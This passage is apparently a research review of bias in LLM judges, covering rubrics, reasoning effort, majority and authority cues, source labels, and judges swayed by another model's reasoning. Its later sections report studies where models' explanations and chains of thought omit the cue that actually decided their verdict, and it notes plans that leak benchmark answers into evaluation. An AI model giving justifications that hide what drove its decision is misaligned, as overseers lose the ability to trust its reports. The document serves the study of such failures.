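If reasoning judges err by crediting the wrong things, telling them what to credit should help. Huang and colleagues tested how well their judges follow such instructions, using pairs of answers in which one is better overall and the other is better on a single dimension, such as verbosity. They asked each judge for an overall verdict, then asked it to consider only that dimension. When the overall verdict was correct, the reasoning judges switched to the other answer 91–97% of the time, and the non-reasoning judges 83–96%. Every model switched more often with reasoning than without it.

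The researchers used this ability in a method called PlanJudge, in which the judge follows an evaluation plan step by step to compare the answers. The researchers can write a plan for each type of problem, the judge can write its own, or the two can be combined. The table shows accuracy on BiasBench.

| Judge | No plan | Researchers' plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
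| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25% | 92.11% | 81.25% | 98.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.00% | 75.00% | 81.25% | 97.50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50% | 87.50% | 75.00% | 93.59% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 67.50% | 82.50% | 83.75% | 95.00% |

With the combined plan, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges nearly disappears. The plan moved scores by 11 to 33 points, mostly more than the 15 or 16 points that separated the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model without it. On this test, the criteria affected scores more than extended reasoning did.

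The prompt for carrying out a plan also tells the judge not to let length influence it. That instruction could explain some of the improvement but not all of it, because it also accompanied the judges' own plans, which didn't help DeepSeek-V3 and made Qwen2.5-32B worse. With their own plans, both reasoning judges got 13 more items right and roughly matched the original scores of their non-reasoning counterparts. Reasoning judges may be better at writing a sensible plan, or at following the instruction about length.

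A more serious problem is that a researcher who knows the benchmark can write its answers into the plan. The plan for RewardBench's ordinary chat items describes the superior response as comprehensive and detailed, and the inferior one as "typically brief". That is how the winning answers differ from the losing ones in that section. The description would also teach a judge to favour length, the bias PlanJudge is supposed to reduce. If the plans for BiasBench contain similar hints about its traps, the scores near 100% are weak evidence of how a judge would do on unfamiliar material.

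The same doubt applies to the safety results for Qwen3-4B, which scored 95.34% with a rubric but no reasoning and 87.70% with reasoning but no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for different parts of RewardBench. They argue that judging safety mainly means applying a policy, and that their rubric supplies one. It defines a good refusal and penalizes both hedged answers that still help with harm and refusals of harmless requests. This explanation is reasonable and matches GPT-4o mini's improvement when Zhou and colleagues gave it stricter instructions. On mathematics and code, the rubric added only 1.5 points while reasoning added 19, because knowing that an answer should be correct doesn't help a judge find the error.

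A rubric also helps only if the judge is capable enough to use it. It raised the 1.7B judge's safety accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, but it lowered the 0.6B judge's from 47.8% to 44.0%. Jayarao and colleagues did not combine the rubric with reasoning, so their results can't show whether the two help independently.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It studies judges that look for omissions in clinical notes written by AI. With a plain instruction to score completeness, letting the judge reason raised its score by 0.101. With the best prompt the researchers wrote by hand, reasoning added only 0.013, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Good criteria apparently provided much of the same benefit as reasoning. With a different prompt, reasoning still raised the score from 0.546 to 0.669, so criteria don't always make reasoning redundant.

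### Reasoning because of a prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting can produce quite different results from a trained reasoning mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict.

The paper also examined the probabilities behind the score a judge writes down. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a judge that scores from 1 to 9 has a probability for each score. The usual method takes the most likely score, while the alternative averages all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives a 55% probability to a 7 and 45% to an 8, the usual method returns 7 and the weighted average is 7.45.

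When Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges score answers and used the average of each judge's scores, the judges were more accurate without writing an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Scoring single answers on RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one. Writing an explanation also made the judges more certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell from 0.101 to 0.060, and that of GPT-4o's fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Wang, Zhang and Choi think this happens because the score follows the one line of argument the judge happens to write, which loses information about how close the decision was.

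When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring them, giving an explanation usually helped, and some small judges did much worse without one. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without an explanation. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was the exception, doing slightly better without one (90.5% compared with 88.6%).

These experiments measure accuracy, not susceptibility to style, but they matter for tests of style. Suppose padding moves the probabilities in the earlier example from 55% for a 7 and 45% for an 8 to 45% and 55%. The judge's average score rises only from 7.45 to 7.55, but its most likely score rises from 7 to 8. If the judge had been 95% certain of a 7, the same shift of ten percentage points would have left its most likely score unchanged. A judge that becomes more certain after writing an explanation can therefore seem to resist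 a style cue because its scores are less sensitive to everything, including small differences in quality.

Having a judge write a short explanation doesn't reliably remove style bias either. All eight judges in Moon and colleagues' study of code wrote out their reasoning, and comments and variable names still swayed them.

### Training a judge to reason

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about judging. The model writes out its reasoning and then scores two answers from 1 to 10. During training, it gains 2 points if it scores the right answer higher and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. It gets smaller rewards for closely matching the reference scores and for leaving a wide enough gap between its two scores. It also gains or loses points depending on whether it formats its output correctly.

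The best comparison is with models trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example outputs. On PandaLM, a test with human verdicts, the 7B model's F1 score (which penalizes both false alarms and misses) was 68.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 75.1 after training with rewards. The improvement was larger in subject areas where more questions required reasoning, though there were only five areas. The judges trained with rewards also gave more consistent verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

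The researchers did not test whether the judges became less swayed by length or formatting. The training prompt includes an instruction to avoid bias from order, length and style, but the reward depends on matching reference scores from GPT-4. If GPT-4 gave extra credit for detail, training rewarded the model for doing the same, regardless of the instruction.

Rewarding longer reasoning didn't help JudgeLRM. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a small bonus for reasoning beyond 120 tokens, the 7B model's F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3. Its overall agreement with people stayed at 78.3%, so the bonus changed which errors the model made more than how many. Because 120 tokens is very short for current reasoning models, the result is weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

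A judge may benefit more from reasoning about bias itself. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang et al. trained separate models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to reason about whether another judge's evaluation was biased. They tested these detectors with eight judges and four biases, including verbosity and sentiment. The 8B detector improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 18.5% and their consistency by 10.9%. A developer can add this kind of reasoning without changing the judge because the detector is a separate model, much like the style extractor in Ji and colleagues' experiment.

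### More and less reasoning effort

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason, through an effort setting or a limit on reasoning tokens. Varying the amount should be a better test than turning reasoning on or off, because any benefit of reasoning should grow with the amount, but the setting often has little effect on how much the model reasons.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on forced-choice questions 720 times at each effort level. The model reasoned visibly in none of the runs at medium effort, 24 of the 720 at high effort and about 22% at maximum effort. Its choices did not clearly change between levels. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) limited GPT-5.1 to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the model used about 117 at every limit. A finding of "no effect of effort" may therefore come from comparing almost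 identical amounts of reasoning.

Where the amount of reasoning did change, accuracy rose for some judges and not for others. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens by default and 10,400 at high effort. It agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time at both settings, though high effort cost four times as much. Agreement for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Perhaps the Gemini judge had already done all the checking it could at its default setting.

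*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at low and medium reasoning effort. The judges marked 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Effort affected neither their accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, nor their leniency, meaning the share of their errors that accepted a wrong answer. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points, so here too the instructions mattered more than the amount of reasoning. But each judge was given the correct answer and mostly needed to compare it with the answer being marked, which takes little reasoning, so the result may not apply to a judge that must solve the problem itself.

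These studies varied reasoning effort but did not add padding or formatting to the answers being judged. The closest evidence on bias comes from tasks other than grading. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer answers reflecting social stereotypes at medium effort than at low effort. Its reasoning averaged only 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort. Many of the low-effort answers had no written reasoning, so the comparison is close to one between some reasoning and none.

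*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five frontier models. With reasoning on, three of them became less likely to change a moral verdict when the demographic details of a case changed, and none became more likely to. This is encouraging, because a demographic detail, like a style cue, should often be irrelevant to the verdict. The models' overall agreement with one another hardly changed. However, the five comparisons involved very different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

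Kraishan's results are less favourable to reasoning. He gave models from four families 30 business decisions, each in a neutral version and in a version with an irrelevant feature, such as a suggested number or a change from "gain" to "loss". In two families he compared the same model with and without reasoning, and in the other two he compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning sibling. The irrelevant feature moved answers slightly more with reasoning in every family, although the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. No model became reliably less biased as it used more reasoning tokens.

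When Kraishan added one line telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the suggested number had less influence on all five decisions that contained one. Five decisions are too few for a firm conclusion (p = 0.057), but extra reasoning did not produce the same improvement.

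## Majority claims, named sources and reasoning-like phrases

Unlike padding, a claim about other people's opinions does not change the text of either answer. A judge could reasonably give such opinions some weight, but in most experiments the claim favours the answer that the dataset marks as worse, so a judge that follows it makes a mistake.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues tested two matched pairs of models in this way. The first is DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the second is Llama 3.3 70B and R1-70b, a version of Llama trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They also tested GPT-4o, which has no reasoning counterpart in the study.

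### False majorities on questions of preference

The first test used four sets of answer pairs with a recorded preference. The researchers added a statement that most people favoured the worse answer. The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.45 | 0.62 → 0.43 | 0.33 |
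| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.35 | 0.85 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.37 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 0.73 → 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.35 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.07 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. V3's accuracy of 0.25 on Emerton means it chose the answer supposedly backed by a majority in three-quarters of the pairs.

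In Wang and colleagues' results, the reasoning model lost less accuracy to majority claims in seven of the eight matched comparisons, and the exception (R1-70b on Orca) is a difference of only 0.03. This contradicts their statement that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to such claims. The paper also describes the two kinds of model as similarly resilient on these datasets, and their average losses are indeed close, at 0.25 for the three non-reasoning models and 0.24 for the two reasoning models. But the averages are close only because of GPT-4o, without which the non-reasoning average is 0.35.

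R1-70b's smaller losses overstate its advantage over Llama, because its accuracy on the Py set was lower to begin with. With the false claim present, R1-70b scored within two points of Llama on three of the four sets, while R1 scored 7 to 13 points above V3 on all four.

Small differences in these results mean little, because V3's accuracy on Emerton varied between tests even with no cue. It was 0.70 in this test, 0.65 in a test of answer order and 0.54 in a test of false authority. Either the samples differed or the measurements are noisy. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

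Reasoning therefore probably helped here, but R1 was still wrong on 63% of the Emerton pairs. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, lost about a third as much accuracy as R1. Something else about GPT-4o, perhaps its training, protected it more than reasoning protected R1.

### Right answers and false authorities

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on exam questions, each with ten options and one correct answer. This task is closer to answering questions than to judging answers, but it shows how a model behaves when it can check a claim itself.

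The false majority claim had little effect on the five judges' average accuracy, which fell by 0.04 in mathematics and didn't change in chemistry. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resilient on factual questions, mainly because R1 was more accurate with and without the claim. Yet the claim swayed R1 more than V3 in mathematics, where R1's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.82 and V3's from 0.56 to 0.54. The history and psychology results are hard to use because the paper gives each reasoning model identical figures for the two subjects, probably through a copying error.

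A false authority did more damage. Here the researchers added a statement that lent expert support to a wrong option.

| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.51 → 0.20 | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.82 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
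| R1-70b (reasoning) | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.61 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.78 |

The comparison between V3 and R1 fits the idea that reasoning helps by letting a judge check the answer. In mathematics, where R1 could work out the solution, the false expert lowered its accuracy by 0.03 and V3's by 0.27. In history, where there is less to work out, the two models started with almost the same accuracy and lost almost the same amount, as they did in psychology.

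The other pair fits less neatly. R1-70b lost more than Llama in every subject except chemistry, and in psychology it lost more than four times as much. Imitating R1's reasoning may have given the model the habit of reconsidering but not the ability to settle the question.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes something similar in its case studies. Models trained to imitate examples of independent judgement wrote that they should not let popular opinion influence them, then gave the wrong answer without doing any analysis. Models without that training often reasoned correctly until they reached the cue, then wrote phrases such as "Maybe I'm misremembering" and deferred to it. Wang and colleagues found the same sequence when R1 reasoned about a chemistry question and gave up its correct first judgement for the expert's wrong one.

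*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models on questions from the same exam collection. V3 again had the lowest accuracy against a false authority, at 0.505, while the newer Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.820. These accuracies reflect both knowledge and resistance to the cue, so the gap doesn't show how much less the authority swayed Kimi-K2.5. No model reached 0.910 under all four of the study's cues. The models were at least as susceptible in preference-style judging as on the factual questions.

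### Citations on the better answer

On the preference pairs, citing an authority in support of the worse answer often made judges more accurate. On Emerton, R1's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and GPT-4o's from 0.66 to 0.80. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may prompt a judge to check the answers more thoroughly.

A newer study supports a simpler explanation. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the tests from Ye and colleagues' CALM framework on seven language-model judges and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The preference pairs came from five datasets, including all four that Wang and colleagues used.

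The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when an invented citation was added to the worse answer, and fell to 0.41 when one was added to the better answer. These models were penalizing the citation wherever it appeared. Citations on the better answer also misled the 2026 language-model judges. R1's gain on Emerton may therefore reflect the same tendency to penalize dubious sources, which helped there because the authority always backed the wrong answer.

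The judges may be right to disfavor invented citations, some of which were implausible. One attributed a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to do this.

### Majority claims and judges released in 2026

The same study compares two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five released in 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Like Weng and colleagues, Lukassen and colleagues take the share of verdicts that change and subtract the share that change when the same prompt is sent again. The result is the excess, and they call a judge biased when the 95% confidence interval for its excess lies wholly above 5 points.

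By that rule, neither a claimed majority nor the name of a famous model biased any of the five newer judges. Answer order changed 37 and 21 verdicts in every 100 beyond chance for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. These are large improvements on the cues that researchers have publicised most.

Other cues still influence newer judges. They reacted to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as the older judges did, and all five newer judges penalized padding on the better answer. Averaged over the study's tests, GPT-4o had an excess of 8.7 points, while the newer judges ranged from 8.6 to 11.3, with only one below GPT-4o. The average depends on which tests are included, but it does not support the idea that newer judges resist cues in general.

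Two newer judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, used hidden reasoning at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 9.7. The larger Claude model averaged 9.3 and the smaller one 9.7. Neither comparison shows a benefit from reasoning or size, but they involve few models and little reasoning.

All seven language-model judges wrote a short explanation before their verdict, and this may have helped with majority claims. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim that 90% of people preferred the other answer and dismissed it, writing, "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B but write no explanation. A majority claim changed 26 and 27 more of their verdicts per 100 than chance would, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The missing explanation is one possible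 cause, but the decision models also had extra training and received their requests in a different form, and Lukassen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, whose tests included majority claims and model names, concludes that a reasoning step makes small Qwen3 judges less biased.

### Warnings that may work too well

To protect their judges, Wang and colleagues tried warning them against each cue in the prompt, showing them five worked examples, and giving them a general instruction to check their own reasoning for bias. On the Truthy pairs, the warning raised V3's accuracy under a false majority claim from 0.43 to 0.72, and the examples raised Llama's from 0.40 to 0.80.

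Those scores are suspiciously high, because the same models had reached only 0.62 and 0.68 without any majority claim. Cancelling the cue's effect would only return a judge to its original accuracy. In the published sample of the worked examples, the majority is wrong, as it always is in the test. A judge could learn from this to pick whichever answer the majority rejects, and it would then fail whenever the majority was right. Testing the majority claim on both the right and the wrong answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with citations, would show whether this happens. Llama's chemistry score is stranger still, at 0.81 with the examples compared with 0.35 with no cue.

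In chemistry, the subject where the researchers tested it, the self-checking instruction produced the same average gains for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The gains were 0.16 against a false authority and 0.08 against a false majority. These results don't support the paper's claim that the instruction works better for reasoning models, or show that such models are better at finding their own biases when asked.

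### "Wait, let me think about it"

R1 tended to choose the second of two answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model treats earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion, because its training examples contain long reasoning that ends in an answer. To test this, they inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase contains no information about either answer, yet it increased the preference for the second one. They call this "superficial reflection bias".

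R1 favours the later answer less than V3 does, which suggests that training a model to reason is not the main cause of that preference. The table gives accuracy with the better answer in each position, before the phrase is inserted. A judge without an order bias would be equally accurate in both positions.

| Preference set | V3, better answer first / second | R1, better answer first / second |
|---|---|---|
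| Emerton | 0.39 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.85 |
| Orca | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.82 |
| Py | 0.61 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Truthy | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.78 |

The average gap is about 35 points for V3 and 11 for R1. V3 also reacted to the inserted phrase much as R1 did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data that the DeepSeek models share, a plausible but untested explanation.

Some evidence suggests that a model trained on R1's style of reasoning can pick up its preference for the second answer. On Emerton, Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the better answer came first (0.90, compared with 0.65 when it came second). R1-70b, the version trained to imitate R1, was more accurate when the better answer came second (0.72, compared with 0.61). On Orca, however, R1-70b slightly favoured the first answer.

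Another explanation is that "wait" often introduces a correction in ordinary writing, so any model trained on human text, even one without reasoning training, might treat it as a sign that the preceding passage was wrong. Testing the phrase on models from other companies would help distinguish between these explanations.

Swapping the answers wouldn't correct for similar phrases inside an answer, where modern models often leave them.

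### Judges shown another model's reasoning

Many models now produce a long chain of reasoning before their answer, and a developer must decide whether the judge should see it. The reasoning is more than a style cue, since it may contain evidence about whether the answer is right, but it can also make a wrong answer look carefully considered.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave ten judges short answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges said only whether they were certain that each answer was correct. The table shows the share of wrong and right answers that each judge accepted on one set of factual questions, Natural Questions, converted from the paper's figures. In each cell, the first number is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

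| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B | Right answers by Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% / 86% | 84% / 96% | 23% / 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% / 29% | 89% / 83% | 17% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% / 23% | 91% / 75% | 18% / 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 91% / 56% | 12% / 63% |

When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, its reasoning badly swayed the weak judge. Tu and colleagues describe the three stronger judges as more selective, and two of those judges accepted far fewer wrong answers. In one example of how a weak judge is misled, Qwen3-8B was asked about the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. It first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a coherent story that ended with the wrong name.

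Much of this selectivity was general strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also went from rejecting 9% of the right answers to rejecting 44%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because more than three-quarters of the answers in this set were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, seeing the reasoning made all three strong judges slightly less accurate.

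Their resistance also disappeared when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. When GPT-4o saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, it accepted 87% of the wrong answers, almost as many as Qwen3-8B did. Reasoning from the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers only from about 30% to 37 or 38%. A judge's resistance seems to depend on how strong it is relative to the model that wrote the reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who uses today's judges to grade the next generation of models.

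Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the chains, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's only from 97.2% to 92.8%. The same sentences usually did less harm at the end of the chain.

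On this test, the stronger judges were swayed more, relative to how much they had accepted before. They may have been better at noticing that something was odd, as in the earlier example of a cue that a weak judge can't perceive. It is reasonable to be suspicious of stray facts about the solar system, but they don't make a correct answer wrong. None of the judges in this study could reason before giving a verdict, so the results are about more capable judges and don't show how a reasoning judge would respond to another model's reasoning.

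### The supposed author of a statement

Labels naming a source can also sway judges, and *The Silent Judge* found that the judges' written justifications can show no sign of this influence. The largest experiment on named sources allows a rough comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no named author, "a person", a person from a particular country, and a named language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

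With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it, most of all on international relations:

| Judge | Type | Fall in agreement, international relations |
|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | reasoning | 24.43% |
| Grok 2 | non-reasoning | 14.22% |
| Mistral | non-reasoning | 4.51% (not significant) |
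| o3-mini | reasoning | 2.64% |

The reasoning models are at opposite ends of the table. The four models come from four companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a reasoning model can still be swayed by a named source.

Deepseek Reasoner's written reasoning shows how a label for the author affected its verdict. The model gave 85% agreement to a statement that Taiwan should be recognised as a sovereign state when the author was "a person", but 0% when the author was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, so it rejected the statement. The reasoning connected an irrelevant label to a rule the model had learned, which may have given the label more influence than it would have had in a quick verdict.

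The effect also varied by topic, so a single average for "source bias" would hide the differences. On the war in Ukraine, the Chinese label lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 23.19%, but on the war in Gaza it raised agreement by 1.17%.

### Framing and model size

The wording of a question can itself favour one answer. Two recent studies compare how this framing affects models of different sizes, but they test models on answering questions, not on judging answers, so their evidence about judges is indirect. The nearest equivalent for a judge would be to ask it which answer is better in one run and which is worse in another.

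Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, worded the same stereotype in two ways, for example "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". They defined framing disparity as a model's bias score on the positive wordings minus its score on the negative ones, so zero means the wording makes no difference to the score. Some of their questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer, so the right response is "unknown".

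On such questions about disability, the disparity fell from 41.4 to 12.3 between the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and from 35.2 to 4.3 between the Qwen models with 3 and 14 billion. But it rose from 6.4 to 26.6 between the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion. The largest model in a family had a smaller disparity than the smallest in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered these questions, similar ones about gender and race, and a test of harmful replies. This is fairly good evidence that size helps among small models. The disparity may be smaller partly because the larger models were less biased under either wording, which limits how large it can be.

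Lim and colleagues also had models consider the opposite wording, write fairness guidelines and then revise their answers. On questions with missing information, this cut the disparity by an average of 92%. Existing debiasing prompts often failed to reduce it, and some made it worse. As with Kraishan's instruction to restate every number, telling the model what to think about seems to have mattered more than having it think longer.

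In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) took 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics and asked about each one in many ways. In one case, a customer wants to sue a shop that has closed, and the model must decide whether the question is about courts or consumer rights. Some versions name the right category, some name a wrong one, and some add a true but misleading detail, such as the customer's dissatisfaction. Under this harsher standard, a case counts as correct only if the model answers every version correctly.

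Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters often did well on average but scored near zero by this standard. Even a fairly consistent model would score low, because a case in the yes-or-no format has at least 54 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. The near-zero scores do show that models of up to 70 billion parameters can't be relied on to give the same answer however someone asks, but they don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from framing.

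## Explanations that justify a verdict a cue produced

When Deepseek Reasoner rejected a statement because its supposed author was Chinese, the model's written reasoning showed that the label had mattered. Many judges' explanations don't show this kind of influence. A short explanation is therefore an unreliable way to check a verdict, because it can praise the text without mentioning that a label decided the outcome.

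Researchers first studied this in models that answer questions. As *The Silent Judge* recounts, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) steered models towards an answer and found that their chain-of-thought reasoning justified the answer without mentioning what had steered them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained for long reasoning by placing a hint in the question. These models often followed the hint, but their reasoning rarely mentioned it.

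### Swapping a label and reading the justification

Researchers test judges in much the same way. They show a judge two texts with a label on each and record its verdict and justification. They then swap the labels, leave the texts unchanged and ask again. If the verdict changes by more than random variation would explain, the labels caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the justification names the label as a reason.

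In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of stories twice. In the first run, the first story in each pair is labelled "written in 2025" and the second "written in 1950". In the second run, the labels are swapped.

| The judge's choice over the two runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The story labelled 2025 both times | 25 |
| The story labelled 1950 both times | 5 |
| The first story both times | 40 |
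| The second story both times | 30 |

The judge chooses the first story in 65 pairs (25 + 40) in the first run and 45 pairs (5 + 40) in the second. Suppose 12 of its 200 justifications give the date as a reason.

Verdict shift rate = 65% − 45% = 20 percentage points

Cue acknowledgement rate = 12 / 200 = 6%

The verdict changed in 30 pairs, 25 towards the newer label and five towards the older one, which gives the net difference of 20 points. *The Silent Judge* defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures it reports are also net differences, so they give only the minimum share of verdicts that the labels could have changed.

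A judge that mentioned the label whenever it overturned a verdict, and only then, would have an acknowledgement rate of about 15% rather than 100%. In each of the 30 pairs where the verdict changed, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one the judge would have given without labels, so the labels overturned about 30 of the 200 verdicts. With 12 mentions, at least 18 overturned verdicts have a justification that leaves the label out.

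### Dates and supposed authors

*The Silent Judge* applied this test to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. The labels gave a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (human, expert, language model or unknown). The table shows how many percentage points the verdicts moved towards the label named first.

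| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

On ELI5, the expert label moved GPT-4o by 18 points against an unknown source, more than twice as much as the human label did.

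None of the about 3,400 justifications, from 34 combinations of judge, dataset and labels with 100 pairs in each, mentioned a label. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Yet where the shifts were larger, the labels must have affected the verdicts. GPT-4o, which shifted by 30 points, chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs under one labelling and in 42 under the other, so between 30 and 86 of its verdicts changed.

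The prompt, however, made judges less likely to mention the cue. They were told to consider correctness and clarity, and then to explain briefly "why this response is better", so a judge that cited the answer's merits was following instructions. Judges were not asked what had influenced their verdicts, and they might give a different account if they were.

*The Silent Judge* describes itself as a study of the faithfulness of reasoning, but its output format had judges give the verdict before the reason. Its results are therefore about explanations written after the verdict.

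A date can also be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. This would justify some of the shift on ELI5, but it's harder to see why a short story should be better because someone wrote it in 2025.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two others, extended the test, using six judges and adding labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Several of GPT-4o's figures are identical in the two papers, so they are probably not independent measurements.

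These are the results on the LitBench stories. Each cell gives the verdict shift in percentage points, followed by the acknowledgement rate.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
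| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

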